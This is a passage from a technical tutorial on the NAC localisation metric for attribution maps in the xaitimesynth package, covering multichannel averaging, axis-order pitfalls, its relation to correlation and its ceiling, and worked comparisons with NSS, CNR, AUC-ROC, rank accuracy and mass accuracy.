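| `std = np.std(a)` | Computes the standard deviation over all steps, dividing by N | 1.8 |
| `if std == 0` | Gives a score of 0 if all attributions are the same | Does not apply |
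| `z = (a - np.mean(a)) / std` | Standardises the attributions | −0.78, −0.22, … |
| `np.mean(z[region])` | Averages the selected z-scores | 1.44 |

The function leaves negative attributions as they are, so a user who wants absolute or positive-only values has to convert them first.

The option to score the locations outside the mask adds little. All the z-scores in a map add up to 0, so the outside score follows from the inside score and the mask share p:

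score outside the mask = −NAC × p / (1 − p)

For the example, this is −1.44 × 0.3/0.7, or −0.62. It can help check the code but contains no new information about the background.

The score is 0 if the mean inside the mask equals the overall mean, if the mask is empty, or if all the attributions are the same. Returning 0 in the last two cases keeps the program running, but strictly speaking the score is undefined because the formula would divide by zero. The test for a constant map is fragile because it checks for a standard deviation of exactly 0. Rounding can make the calculated mean of identical values differ very slightly from them. The standard deviation then equals that tiny difference, so every z-score, and therefore the NAC, is either 1 or −1. A missing value (NaN) passes both tests and makes the result NaN, so it is sensible to check for missing values and constant maps before calling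 the function.

### Several sensor channels

Colour channels describe the same place in an image, but the channels of a time series can come from different sensors, and a feature may appear in only one of them. The dataset in xaitimesynth's *Multivariate Time Series* has three channels. One class has a raised level in the first two and a brief pulse in the third, and the package stores a separate mask for each feature in each channel. Pooling the channels, as is done with colour, would lose the information about which channel mattered.

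`nac_score` keeps the channels apart but then averages over all of them by default. Suppose the ten-step example is the first of three channels and the other two contain no feature. Their masks are empty, so they score 0, and the result is

(1.44 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.48

A nearly perfect explanation now looks mediocre. The same thing happens when a class has no feature. In xaitimesynth's *Data Structure*, 15 of the 30 series belong to such a class and therefore have no mask. If the other 15 averaged 1, the default average would be 0.5, because it counts the series without masks as 0.

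Users can avoid these zeros in two ways. They can set `average=None` so that the function returns every score separately, then drop the pairs whose mask is empty and average the rest. They can also restrict the calculation to chosen samples or channels from the start. xaitimesynth's *Package Overview* shows how to do this for a single class with other metrics. It selects that class's attributions, then passes the positions of the same samples to the function so that the masks match.

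Dropping the empty channels corrects the average, but the score still can't show which channel received most of the attribution, because standardising each channel separately removes the differences in size between them. Suppose two explanations of the three-channel series, A and B, both have the attributions from the example in the first channel and only zeros in the third. In A, the second channel also has only zeros. In B, it has the first channel's values multiplied by ten, although the series has no feature in that channel.

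| Way of scoring | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| `nac_score` with its default average | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Only the channel with a feature | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| All 30 values standardised together | 2.87 | −0.09 |

Explanation B puts ten elevenths of its attribution in the wrong channel, but only the last row shows this. The mean and standard deviation for that row come from all 30 values, and the mask covers three of them. The mask's share of the values is therefore 0.1 instead of 0.3, which raises the highest possible score to 3, so 2.87 and 1.44 are not on the same scale.

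Joint standardisation needs attributions that are comparable between channels. Attributions that divide up the model's output are comparable because they all have the output's units. Gradients may not be, because a sensor that records in millivolts will have gradients a thousand times smaller than one that records the same signal in volts. The joint score is the better choice if the attributions are comparable and the question is whether the explanation highlights the right sensor. If the question is only about timing, scoring each channel separately is enough.

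If an attribution method gives one value per time step for all channels together, the channel masks have to be combined too. A time step belongs to the combined mask if any channel has a feature there. xaitimesynth uses the same "or" operation to merge several features of one class.

### Averaging over samples

By default, `nac_score` averages the individual scores, so every sample counts equally. Averaging all the z-scores together would give more weight to samples with large masks. A sample's highest possible score still depends on the size of its mask, so it helps to report the mask shares.

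A mean can also hide very uneven results. Arras and colleagues report the standard deviation and median alongside each mean. Grad-CAM's mean relevance rank accuracy was 0.17 but its median was 0.01, so on at least half of the questions it placed almost none of its highest attributions on the right object. NAC can be just as uneven, and the median takes no extra work to compute.

The evaluator also chooses which samples to include. Arras and colleagues scored only questions that the network answered correctly, because a network that answers wrongly may have relied on another part of the scene. This is reasonable, but the result then applies only to correct predictions.

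They also discarded Grad-CAM maps that were zero everywhere, whereas `nac_score` would count each of them as 0. If a method produces 20 blank maps in 100 and averages 1.0 on the rest, it scores 1.0 when blank maps are discarded and 0.8 when they count as 0. A blank map is a failure of the method, so discarding it overstates the method's performance. The clearest report gives both the average over usable maps and the number of blank ones, and compares methods on the same samples.

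### Axis order and other traps

The documentation of xaitimesynth is inconsistent about the order of the axes. `nac_score` takes arrays with the axes ordered as samples, time steps and channels. The code listing in Baer's paper and the project description that Baer published with the software both put channels before time steps. In the *Package Overview*, a comment gives the order that `nac_score` takes, but the code next to it copies the shape of the data, which has channels before time steps unless the user changes a setting described in the *Usage Guide*. The guide to the metrics says that the functions detect arrays with channels before time steps and rearrange them, but it later advises users to do this themselves.

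The second piece of advice is safer, since you can't tell the order from an array's shape if there are as many channels as time steps. The command `np.transpose(attributions, (0, 2, 1))` converts an array from channels first to channels last. The version that produced a score is also worth recording, since PyPI (2026) lists two releases in March 2026 alone, 0.1.0 and 0.1.1.

Anyone who writes the calculation from scratch should check how the software defines the standard deviation. NumPy, which xaitimesynth uses, divides by N, but PyTorch and pandas default to N − 1. Dividing by N − 1 makes the standard deviation slightly larger and the score slightly smaller. The difference in the score is about 0.5% for a series of 100 steps and negligible for an image, but in the ten-step example the NAC falls from 1.44 to 1.37.

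That makes the example a convenient test for new code. Another good test is to use the mask itself as the attribution map. With a mask share of 0.3, every channel that contains a feature should score 1.53. A different score indicates a mistake in the axis order, the mask alignment or the standard deviation.

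## What the mean z-score inside a mask measures

NAC is the Pearson correlation between the attribution map and the mask, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the share of the image that the mask covers. This is why the score has a ceiling and why it is higher for maps that fill the mask evenly.

### NAC as a correlation

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 to 1. Standardising both lists, multiplying them location by location and taking the mean of the products gives r.

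The attributions are already standardised as z-scores. The mask can go through the same step, even though it contains only ones and zeros. Its mean is the mask share, p. Since 0 and 1 equal their own squares, the mean of the squared entries is also p, so the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The correlation over N locations is therefore

r = [z₁(l₁ − p) + … + z_N(l_N − p)] / [N √(p(1 − p))]

The z-scores add up to 0, so the terms containing −p cancel out and the top line becomes the sum of the z-scores inside the mask. The mask has pN locations and NAC is the mean z-score there, so this sum is pN × NAC. Substituting it gives

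r = NAC × p / √(p(1 − p)) = NAC × √(p / (1 − p))

and solving for NAC gives

NAC = r × √((1 − p) / p)

In the ten-step example from the previous section, p is 0.3 and the square root is 1.528, so the correlation between the attributions and the mask is 1.444/1.528, or 0.95. When one of the lists is binary, r is called the point-biserial correlation. Statistical software often has a function for it, which provides another way to check a NAC calculation.

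Squaring r gives the share of the map's variance that comes from the difference between the inside and the outside of the mask. In the example this is 89.4%. Differences among the three steps inside the mask account for another 6.2%, and differences among the seven steps outside for 4.4%. Uneven attributions inside the mask therefore lower a map's score, as do stray attributions outside it.

The identity also links NAC to the mean squared error between attributions and mask, which Baer includes in the same package. That error depends on the units of the attributions. But if you first shift and rescale the map to fit the mask as closely as possible, the remaining error is p(1 − p)(1 − r²). Among maps with a positive NAC on the same mask, a higher NAC therefore means a smaller remaining error.

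Bylinskii and colleagues describe NSS as a discrete approximation of the correlation between a saliency map and a blurred fixation map. NSS and the correlation are not exactly proportional, because NSS uses the fixated points and the correlation uses the blurred version. In their baselines, the ratio of mean NSS to mean correlation is 2.4 for the map that always predicts the centre, 3.1 for a single observer and 3.3 for infinitely many observers. With a binary mask, both measures use the mask itself, so the ratio is √((1 − p)/p) for every map, where p is the fraction of pixels inside the mask.

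### The ceiling

Since r cannot exceed 1, NAC cannot exceed √((1 − p)/p):

| Mask share | 1% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 9.95 | 4.90 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.00 |

The ceiling falls as the mask grows because the locations inside the mask also count towards the map's mean and standard deviation. A few high locations can be far above the mean, but if half of the locations are high, the mean rises to halfway between the low and high values. When the mask covers 80% of the map, the ceiling is only 0.5.

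A NAC of 1.2 is nearly perfect if the mask covers 40% of the map, but corresponds to a correlation of 0.12 if the mask covers 1%. The range of −3 to +3 in xaitimesynth's documentation is correct only for a mask that covers 10% of the map. The lowest possible score is the negative of the highest, and a map gets it when all values inside the mask are equal and all values outside it equal a single higher value.

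If the mask contains a single location, p is 1/N and the ceiling is √(N − 1). This is the limit on how many standard deviations the largest of N numbers can lie above their mean, which Goroncy and Rychlik trace to work by Thompson in 1935 and Scott in 1936. For one fixation on an image of 1,024 by 768 pixels, NSS cannot exceed 887. The theoretical range that Bylinskii and colleagues give for NSS, minus infinity to plus infinity, holds only if the image can be of any size.

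### The score outside the mask

NAC and the mask share p determine the score outside the mask, so a high score inside and a low score outside are the same finding. The gap between the two scores adds no further information because it always equals NAC/(1 − p), which is 2.06 for the ten-step example.

The highest individual z-scores outside the mask are more useful for studying the background. They show whether the map has a second peak there, which an average over the whole background can hide.

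### Which map scores highest

In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) proved that the saliency map with the highest expected NSS is the fixation density, which gives the probability of a fixation at every pixel.

Let dᵢ be the probability that a fixation falls on pixel i, and qᵢ the standardised value of the map there. The expected NSS is d₁q₁ + … + d_Nq_N. All standardised maps have the same mean and the same sum of squares, so one common shift and one common positive scaling can give every candidate map the mean and sum of squares of d. This doesn't change which candidate is best. If q′ is a map after this step, then

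sum of dᵢq′ᵢ = ½ [sum of dᵢ² + sum of q′ᵢ² − sum of (dᵢ − q′ᵢ)²]

The first two sums on the right are the same for every candidate, so the expression is largest when the last sum is 0, which happens only if q′ equals d. The one exception is a completely flat density, for which every map has an expected NSS of 0.

Suppose an image has four pixels with fixation probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. A map with these values has an expected NSS of 0.92. A map with the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, which puts the pixels in the right order but spaces them evenly, gets 0.89. A map that marks only the most likely pixel gets 0.81.

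The same proof covers masks. A viewer who looks only inside the mask and is equally likely to fixate each of its K locations has a fixation density of 1/K inside the mask and 0 outside. The expected NSS for this viewer is the mean z-score inside the mask, which is NAC. The mask divided by K therefore gets the highest possible score. Adding a constant to a map or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change its score, so every map with one value inside the mask and a single lower value outside also gets the highest score, and no other map does.

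The map that scores highest on fixations peaks where people are most likely to look. On a mask, a map scores highest when it has one value throughout the mask and a lower value everywhere else. If a classifier recognises a bird mainly from its beak and slightly from its wings, an accurate attribution map has different values on the two parts, so it scores below the maximum on a mask of the whole bird.

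### Even filling and single spikes

An extreme case is a map of 100 locations with a mask of 20, where the map has the value 1 at one location inside the mask and 0 everywhere else. Its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.0995. The spike has a z-score of 9.95, and the other 19 locations in the mask have a z-score of −0.10 each. The score is

NAC = (9.95 − 19 × 0.10) / 20 = 0.40

The ceiling is 2, so the map gets a fifth of the highest possible score although all of its attribution is inside the mask and its relevance mass accuracy is therefore perfect. Other maps with only the values 1 and 0 show how the score depends on coverage:

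| Locations with value 1 inside the mask (of 20) | Locations with value 1 outside (of 80) | NAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.53 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.22 |

A map that marks half of the object and nothing else scores 1.33. A map that marks the whole object and ten background locations scores 1.53, although a third of its attribution is outside the object. This ranking is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know how well the map outlines the object. It is a problem if the model relied on only half of the object, because the less accurate explanation then gets the higher score.

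The penalty for spikes grows with resolution. In a 224 by 224 pixel image with a mask share of 20%, a single bright pixel inside the mask scores 0.02, which is close to chance. Attribution methods that produce a few scattered bright pixels therefore tend to score lower than methods that produce smooth blobs, even if both highlight the right object. Blurring a sparse map can raise its score considerably, as long as the blur stays mostly inside the mask.

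### Changes to the values of the map

Like NSS, NAC stays the same if you add a constant to every attribution or multiply them all by a positive number. Squaring, taking logarithms and clipping (replacing every value above a limit with the limit) generally change it, even though none of them reverses the order of two non-negative values.

The size of the change depends on how uneven the map is. The table compares the ten-step example with a map of 100 locations and a mask that covers 20 of them. In the larger map, one location inside the mask has the value 100, the other 19 have the value 10, and the 80 outside it have the value 0.

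| Change | Ten-step example | Map with one strong location |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 1.10 |
| Add 5, or multiply by 10 | 1.44 | 1.10 |
| Square every value | 1.38 | 0.48 |
| Take the logarithm of 1 + value | 1.40 | 1.96 |
| Clip at 3 (left) or at 10 (right) | 1.46 | 2.00 |

In all these versions, every location inside the mask has a higher value than every location outside it, so a metric based only on ranks, such as AUC-ROC, would give each one a perfect score. NAC ranges from 0.48 to 2.00 for the larger map. Clipping gives the best result because it makes the 20 values equal, and squaring gives the worst because it exaggerates the one strong location.

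The score of a log-transformed map depends on the constant added to avoid taking the logarithm of 0. In the ten-step example, adding 0.001 instead of 1 lowers the score from 1.40 to 1.13, because the logarithm then puts the zeros far below the two stray ones outside the mask. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the score, since changing it only rescales the values.

Kümmerer and colleagues found effects of this size in real saliency models. They tested six models on 1,003 photographs, using fixations from 15 people. The best model, DeepGaze II, had an NSS of 2.49 when its predicted density was used as the map. Respacing the values so that all levels were equally common, without changing their order, lowered the NSS to 1.33 but left the AUC-ROC at 0.884. The weakest model, AIM, scored 1.50 with its own density, so the change in spacing alone put the best model behind the worst. Log-density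 maps also did badly on NSS, and with these maps NSS and AUC-ROC ranked the top two models in opposite orders.

They solved this by deriving a separate map for each metric from the same model. This works for saliency models because they can predict a probability, which determines the best map for each metric. An attribution can't be read as a probability, and the best map for NAC is the mask itself, which the method is not supposed to have access to. The practical alternative is to score the values as the method produces them, or to choose one transformation in advance and apply it to every method. If someone tries several transformations and reports the highest score, that score reflects the choice of transformation as well as the quality of the explanation.

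### Four criteria for a good measure

Wilming and colleagues rated eight measures used in 25 articles on saliency models. They looked for an intuitive scale, few parameters, robustness against extreme values, and reliable results from little data. By an intuitive scale they meant mainly that a reader should be able to see how far a score is from the best possible one without an outside reference. Their ratings for NSS and two related measures were:

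| Criterion | NSS | AUC-ROC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive scale | Neutral | Good | Neutral |
| Few parameters | Good | Good | Poor |
| Robustness | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Low data demand | Good | Good | Poor |

They recommended AUC-ROC on these grounds. However, the ratings apply to fixations, and some change with a mask. The rating for scale improves because the ceiling gives the perfect score. Low data demand matters less because every location already has a label. The formula still has no parameters, but preparing the map and the mask involves choices that act like parameters, such as how to treat negative attributions. Correlation did badly on parameters and data because it requires estimating the fixation density. A mask needs no such estimate, so NAC and correlation have the same strengths and weaknesses on a given mask.

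The poor rating for robustness still applies. A single extreme value affects NAC through both the mean and the standard deviation. If step 5 of the ten-step example, which is inside the mask, rises from 5 to 50, the standard deviation rises from 1.8 to 14.8 and the other values become almost negligible relative to step 5. The NAC falls from 1.44 to 0.89, even though there is now more attribution inside the mask. If step 10, outside the mask, rises from 0 to 50 instead, the NAC falls from an excellent 1.44 to −0.16, which is below chance.

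Bylinskii and colleagues describe the opposite effect for fixations, where an extreme value at a fixated point produces a high NSS. Both results are correct because the average is taken over different numbers of points. With 20 fixations on a large image, one enormous z-score divided by 20 still gives a high average, but a mask may contain thousands of pixels, and the same z-score divided by thousands is close to 0. If one pixel dominates a map, it is worth recomputing the NAC with that pixel clipped and reporting both scores.

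Wilming and colleagues also point out that NSS gives no extra credit for places where several viewers agree. It is a plain mean, so if every viewer has the same number of fixations, scoring all the fixations together gives the same result as scoring each viewer separately and averaging. For masks, this means a score can be broken down by region. If a mask covers a face of 300 pixels with a mean z-score of 2 and a bag of 100 pixels with a mean z-score of 0, the NAC is (300 × 2 + 100 × 0)/400, or 1.5. Reporting the two regional means would show that the map missed the bag.

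### Dividing by the spread within the regions

Research on medical images often uses the contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR), which compares the same two regions but has a different denominator. The task is phrase grounding, which means finding the part of an image that a phrase describes. *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing* (2022) introduced MS-CXR, a set of chest X-rays in which radiologists linked phrases from real reports to boxes on the image. A model computes how similar a phrase is to each part of the X-ray, and the score for the resulting map is

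CNR = |mean inside − mean outside| / √(variance inside + variance outside)

CNR does not require a cut-off to turn the map into an outline, which is useful because some clinical users may prefer to see a heatmap. Average scores for the six systems in the study ranged from 0.77 to 1.14. Scores also varied by condition. The best system scored 1.45 for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, but 0.74 for pneumothorax, where air collects around the lung.

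NAC divides by the standard deviation of the whole map, which includes the contrast between the two regions. A larger contrast therefore also increases the denominator, and the score levels off at the ceiling. CNR divides only by the variation within the regions, so it grows without limit as a map approaches a perfect match, and for the mask itself the formula divides by zero. In the ten-step example, the means differ by 3.71 and the variances are 0.67 and 0.20, so the CNR is 3.71/√0.87, or 3.98.

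CNR has the advantage that it doesn't depend directly on the size of the mask. Repeating the seven steps outside the mask in the ten-step example lengthens the series to 17 steps but leaves the CNR at 3.98. The NAC rises from 1.44 to 2.02 because the mask's share of the series falls from 30% to 18%.

The two scores can also rank maps differently. On the mask of 20 locations, the map that marks half of the object and nothing else has a CNR of 1.00, while the map that marks the whole object and 20 locations of background has a CNR of 1.73. NAC ranks them the other way, at 1.33 and 1.22. CNR weights the variances inside and outside the mask equally, whatever the size of each region, so unevenness inside a small mask lowers CNR more than it lowers NAC.

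CNR is at least as sensitive to changes in the spacing of the values. *GSSMD* (2020), a paper on measuring the quality of laboratory assays, lists this sensitivity as a major limitation and warns that a high CNR does not guarantee that the two groups are easy to tell apart. The map with one strong location has a CNR of 0.74, which falls to 0.28 if you square the values and rises to 5.19 if you take the logarithm of 1 + value.

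The absolute value in the CNR formula is a more serious problem, because it removes the sign. Reversing the sign of every attribution in the ten-step example changes its NAC from 1.44 to −1.44 but leaves the CNR at 3.98, so a map that is lowest where it should be highest still gets a high CNR. Later studies use the same name for versions with and without the absolute value. *Generate to Ground* (2025) keeps it, *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) drops it, and *Zero-Shot Medical Phrase Grounding with Off-the-shelf Diffusion Models* (2024) defines both versions.

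Taking the absolute value also raises the chance level. If half of the maps have a signed CNR of +0.5 and half have −0.5, the signed average is 0 but the absolute average is 0.5. The lowest pneumothorax score in the 2022 study, 0.21 for a baseline system, may therefore be no better than chance. Signed CNR avoids this problem and is the version to compare with NAC.

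## Comparing the score with ranking-based metrics

Four common localisation metrics use only the order of the attributions: AUC-ROC, AUC-PR, relevance rank accuracy and the pointing game. A fifth, relevance mass accuracy, uses the size of the attributions, as NAC does. A map with the highest possible NAC always gets a perfect score on the four ranking metrics, but a map with a perfect score on all four can have a NAC close to 0.

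### How each metric works

AUC-ROC is the probability that a random location inside the mask has a higher attribution than a random location outside it. It is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, hence the name. In *Metrics for Saliency Models Validation*, Mancas and Riche (2025) describe this calculation as treating the map as a detector. Every location above some threshold counts as a detection. As the threshold falls, the share of the mask detected and the share of the background wrongly detected both rise from 0 to 1. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second. A random map scores 0.5 on average.

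AUC-PR uses the same thresholds but plots precision against recall. Precision is the share of detected locations that lie inside the mask, and recall is the share of the mask detected. A random map scores about the mask share, p. Mistakes at the top of the ranking lower AUC-PR more than AUC-ROC. Suppose a mask covers 20 of 100 locations, and ten background locations rank above all 20. AUC-ROC is 70/80, or about 0.88, because each location in the mask ranks above 70 of the 80 outside. AUC-PR is only about 0.47, because the first ten detections are all wrong.

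Relevance rank accuracy uses a single threshold. For a mask of K locations, it is the share of the K highest attributions that lie inside the mask. In the example just given, it is 0.5. The pointing game uses only the highest attribution, so one map can score only 0 or 1, and the result means little until you average it over many maps.

Relevance mass accuracy is the sum of the attributions inside the mask divided by the sum of all attributions. In the ten-step example from earlier sections, the mask contains the values 4, 5 and 3, and the largest value outside is 1, so all four ranking metrics are perfect. Mass accuracy is 12/14, or 0.86, because the two stray values outside the mask count towards the total.

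Mancas and Riche sort metrics for gaze prediction into families, with NSS under "value-based" and AUC-ROC under "location-based". Their value-based family also includes the percentile score, which replaces the saliency at each fixation with the share of the map that has a lower value. This score depends only on the order of the saliency values, so the families do not quite match the distinction between metrics that use the size of those values and metrics that use only their order.

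### Ties

Attribution maps often contain equal values. Grad-CAM sets many locations to exactly 0, and methods that work on patches give every pixel in a patch the same value. AUC-ROC handles this well by counting a tie between an inside and an outside location as half a win. The other ranking metrics depend on how the software breaks the tie. The extreme case is a flat map, with the same positive value everywhere. From the code of xaitimesynth, its scores on a mask share of 0.2 are as follows:

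| Metric | Score of a flat map |
|---|---|
| NAC | 0 |
| AUC-ROC | 0.5 |
| AUC-PR | 0.6 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Depends on which of the equal values the sorting routine returns first |
| Pointing game | 1 if the first location is in the mask, otherwise 0 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.2 |

The AUC-PR of 0.6 is misleading, since a flat map contains no information and the documentation gives the mask share, 0.2, as the baseline. The code starts the curve at a precision of 1 and a recall of 0, then draws a straight line to the next point. For a flat map, the next point is the end of the curve, at a precision of 0.2, so the area under the line is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. Average precision, which multiplies each increase in recall by the precision at its end, would give 0.2. The function can also rescale AUC-PR so that the baseline becomes 0 and a perfect map scores 1, but the flat map then scores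 0.5. Anyone using this function on maps with large blocks of equal values should check its results against average precision.

Rank accuracy has a similar problem with partly blank maps. Suppose a map has the value 1 at ten of the 20 locations in the mask and 0 everywhere else. After those ten, the software has to fill the rest of the top 20 from 90 locations tied at zero. Depending on which ones it picks, the rank accuracy can be anything from 0.5 to 1. Picking at random gives 0.56 on average.

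Saving a map can also create ties. Kümmerer and colleagues rounded the predictions of six saliency models to 256 levels, the precision of an ordinary greyscale image, and recomputed AUC-ROC. The best model, DeepGaze II, fell from 0.884 to 0.879, while the weakest lost only 0.0003. Better models give very small values to large areas of the image, and rounding turns these into ties. Respacing the values evenly before rounding removed almost all of the loss. For attribution maps, storing the unrounded values is simpler.

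Empty masks can also confuse comparisons between metrics. For an empty mask, xaitimesynth gives an AUC-ROC of 0.5 but a score of 0 on the other five metrics. If only one of three channels contains a feature and the map for that channel is perfect, the default average is therefore 0.67 for AUC-ROC and 0.33 for rank accuracy. Dropping the channels without a feature, as with NAC, returns both to 1.

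### Five maps and six metrics

The next table compares the metrics on maps with 100 locations, of which 20 are in the mask. Map A is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and each other map differs from it in one way. The AUC-PR values follow the calculation in xaitimesynth.

| Map | NAC | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR | Rank accuracy | Pointing game | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 inside, 0 outside | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
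| B: one inside value raised to 100 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C: one outside value raised to 100 | −0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.17 |
| D: half of the outside raised to 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| E: all of the outside raised to 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.33 |

In map B, the large value has a high z-score but leaves the other 19 locations in the mask just below the map's mean, as the single spike did in the previous section. No attribution has moved outside the mask, and every location inside it still ranks above every location outside, so the other five metrics do not change. Of the six, only NAC reflects how unevenly the map fills the mask. For a user who only wants to know whether the attribution is in the right place, the lower NAC wrongly suggests a problem.

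Map C has the same large value, but outside the mask. The 20 locations in the mask again lie just below the mean, and with no high z-score among them to compensate, NSS is slightly negative. Each of them still ranks above 79 of the 80 outside locations, so AUC-ROC is 0.9875. Rank accuracy is 19/20 because the large value takes one of the top 20 places. The pointing game records a miss because the map's maximum is outside the mask, and mass accuracy falls to 20/120.

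Which of these results is most useful depends on what caused the stray value. If it is a numerical artefact at the edge of the image, AUC-ROC and rank accuracy are more useful because it barely affects them. But if the model based its decision on one small thing outside the mask, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, an AUC-ROC of 0.99 would hide the most important fact about the explanation, while a NAC near 0, a failed pointing game and a low mass accuracy would all draw attention to it. These scores cannot distinguish the two cases, so a map with a high AUC-ROC and a NAC near 0 is worth inspecting.

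Maps D and E have weak attribution in the background. The ranking metrics give the same score for a background value of 0.5 as for 0, because both are below 1. Mass accuracy counts all the background attribution, so it falls to 0.50 in map D and to 0.33 in map E, where the weak attribution covers the whole background. NAC falls to 1.60 in map D but returns to 2.00 in map E, because a perfect NAC requires only a single value inside the mask and a single lower value outside it.

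### False positives and misses

Bylinskii and colleagues describe the same contrast for gaze prediction, where a false positive is saliency assigned to a place nobody looked at. AUC-ROC depends mostly on the highest thresholds, where it measures how many fixations the map's peaks capture, and largely ignores low-valued false positives. They conclude that all false positives reduce NSS, and show two saliency maps with similar AUC-ROC scores, where the map with more false positives has a lower NSS.

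Map E is an exception to that conclusion. As weak attribution at 0.5 spreads over the background, NAC falls to a minimum of 1.57 when about two-thirds of the background is covered, then rises as the background becomes more even. NAC therefore penalises patchy background attribution, but not weak attribution spread evenly. Mass accuracy penalises both, and is the better choice if the total amount of background attribution matters.

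The metrics differ much less in how they treat misses. Bylinskii and colleagues took maps of human fixations, set a random share of the above-average pixels to 0, and scored the damaged maps. To compare the metrics, they expressed each drop in score as a percentage of the distance from the best achievable score to chance.

| Share of salient pixels removed | NSS | Loss | AUC-ROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
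| None | 3.29 | 0% | 0.92 | 0% |
| 25% | 2.66 | 19% | 0.85 | 17% |
| 50% | 2.18 | 34% | 0.77 | 36% |
| 75% | 1.57 | 52% | 0.67 | 60% |

In practice the two metrics also tend to rank saliency models similarly. Bylinskii and colleagues ranked the models on their benchmark by each metric. Within a group of five metrics that includes NSS and AUC-ROC, the rank correlations between pairs ranged from 0.76 to 0.98. Agreement may be weaker for attribution maps, which can be much spikier than maps built to predict gaze.

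### From NAC to mass accuracy

Mass accuracy and NAC are linked by a short formula. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the whole map. The mean inside the mask is μ + NAC × σ, by the definition of NAC. With N locations, the attribution inside the mask adds up to pN times that mean, and the total attribution is Nμ. Dividing the first by the second gives

mass accuracy = p × (1 + NAC × σ/μ)

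For the ten-step example this is 0.3 × (1 + 1.44 × 1.8/1.4), or 0.86, as before.

If the total attribution is positive, mass accuracy is above the mask share exactly when NAC is positive. The two scores therefore always agree on whether a map is better or worse than chance, although they can disagree about how much. AUC-ROC can disagree with both, as map C shows.

The disagreement about size comes from σ/μ, the spread of the map relative to its mean. Maps A and E both have a NAC of 2, but σ/μ is 2 for map A and 0.33 for map E. Adding a positive constant to every attribution raises μ without changing σ, so it moves mass accuracy towards the mask share but does not change NAC. Mass accuracy therefore makes sense only if an attribution of 0 means "no contribution". If the zero point is arbitrary, as it is after rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1, NAC is safer.

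Negative attributions cause more trouble for mass accuracy than for NAC. If step 10 of the ten-step example changes from 0 to −5, the total falls to 9 and the mass accuracy becomes 12/9, or 1.33, although the xaitimesynth documentation gives its range as 0 to 1. If the total is zero or negative, the function returns 0, even when all the positive attribution lies inside the mask. Converting signed maps to positive-only or absolute values first avoids both problems.

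### What happens when ranks replace the values

AUC-ROC is closely related to NAC as well. Suppose a map has no ties, and someone replaces its N attributions with their ranks, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest, before computing NAC. The rank of a location in the mask is the number of outside locations below it plus its position among the K locations in the mask. On average, the first part is AUC-ROC × (N − K) and the second is (K + 1)/2. Subtracting the mean of all the ranks, (N + 1)/2, leaves (N − K) × (AUC-ROC − 0.5). In a large map the standard deviation of the ranks is N/√12, so

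NAC of the ranks = √12 × (1 − p) × (AUC-ROC − 0.5)

For a given mask, AUC-ROC therefore measures the same thing as NAC computed on evenly spaced ranks instead of the original values. These ranks cannot all be equal inside the mask, so even a perfect ranking scores only 1.39 at a mask share of 0.2, where the maximum NAC is 2.

This explains the two NSS scores for DeepGaze II in the previous section, 2.49 for the density map and 1.33 for the version with evenly spaced values. The formula applies to the evenly spaced map because its values are in effect ranks and the fixated pixels are a negligible share of the image. Both maps have an AUC-ROC of 0.8835, so the formula gives √12 × 0.3835 = 1.33. That score contains no information beyond the AUC-ROC. The difference between 1.33 and 2.49 comes entirely from the model's predictions of how much more likely some places are than others.

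Kümmerer and colleagues also simulated 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from a known fixation density and used them to score several maps derived from that density. A map with evenly spaced values had an AUC-ROC of 0.897 and an NSS of 1.37. A blurred version of the density had a slightly lower AUC-ROC of 0.892, because blurring changes the order of some pixels, but a much higher NSS of 2.02. The two metrics therefore ranked these maps in opposite orders, although both maps were derived from the true density.

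### A model with normally distributed attributions

Maps A to E are extreme. For a more ordinary case, suppose that the attributions inside and outside the mask both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is d inside and 0 outside. The mean of the whole map is then pd. Its variance is 1, from the spread within each region, plus p(1 − p)d², from the difference between the regions. Subtracting the overall mean from d and dividing by the overall standard deviation gives

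NAC = (1 − p)d / √(1 + p(1 − p)d²)

For AUC-ROC, take one random value from inside the mask and subtract one from outside. The difference follows a normal distribution with mean d and variance 2, so the probability that it is positive is

AUC-ROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The mask share does not appear in this formula.

| Separation d | AUC-ROC | NAC at p = 0.2 | NAC at p = 0.4 |
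|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.54 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.09 |

NAC can fall from 0.74 on a dataset with small objects to 0.54 on one with large objects, even though the attribution method separates object from background equally well in both. AUC-ROC would correctly stay at 0.76. AUC-PR and rank accuracy also depend on the mask share, but they rise as it grows because any pixel is more likely to fall inside a larger mask. At d = 1, AUC-PR rises from about 0.46 to 0.68 between the two mask shares, and rank accuracy from 0.46 to 0.63. The next section covers ways to allow for mask size.

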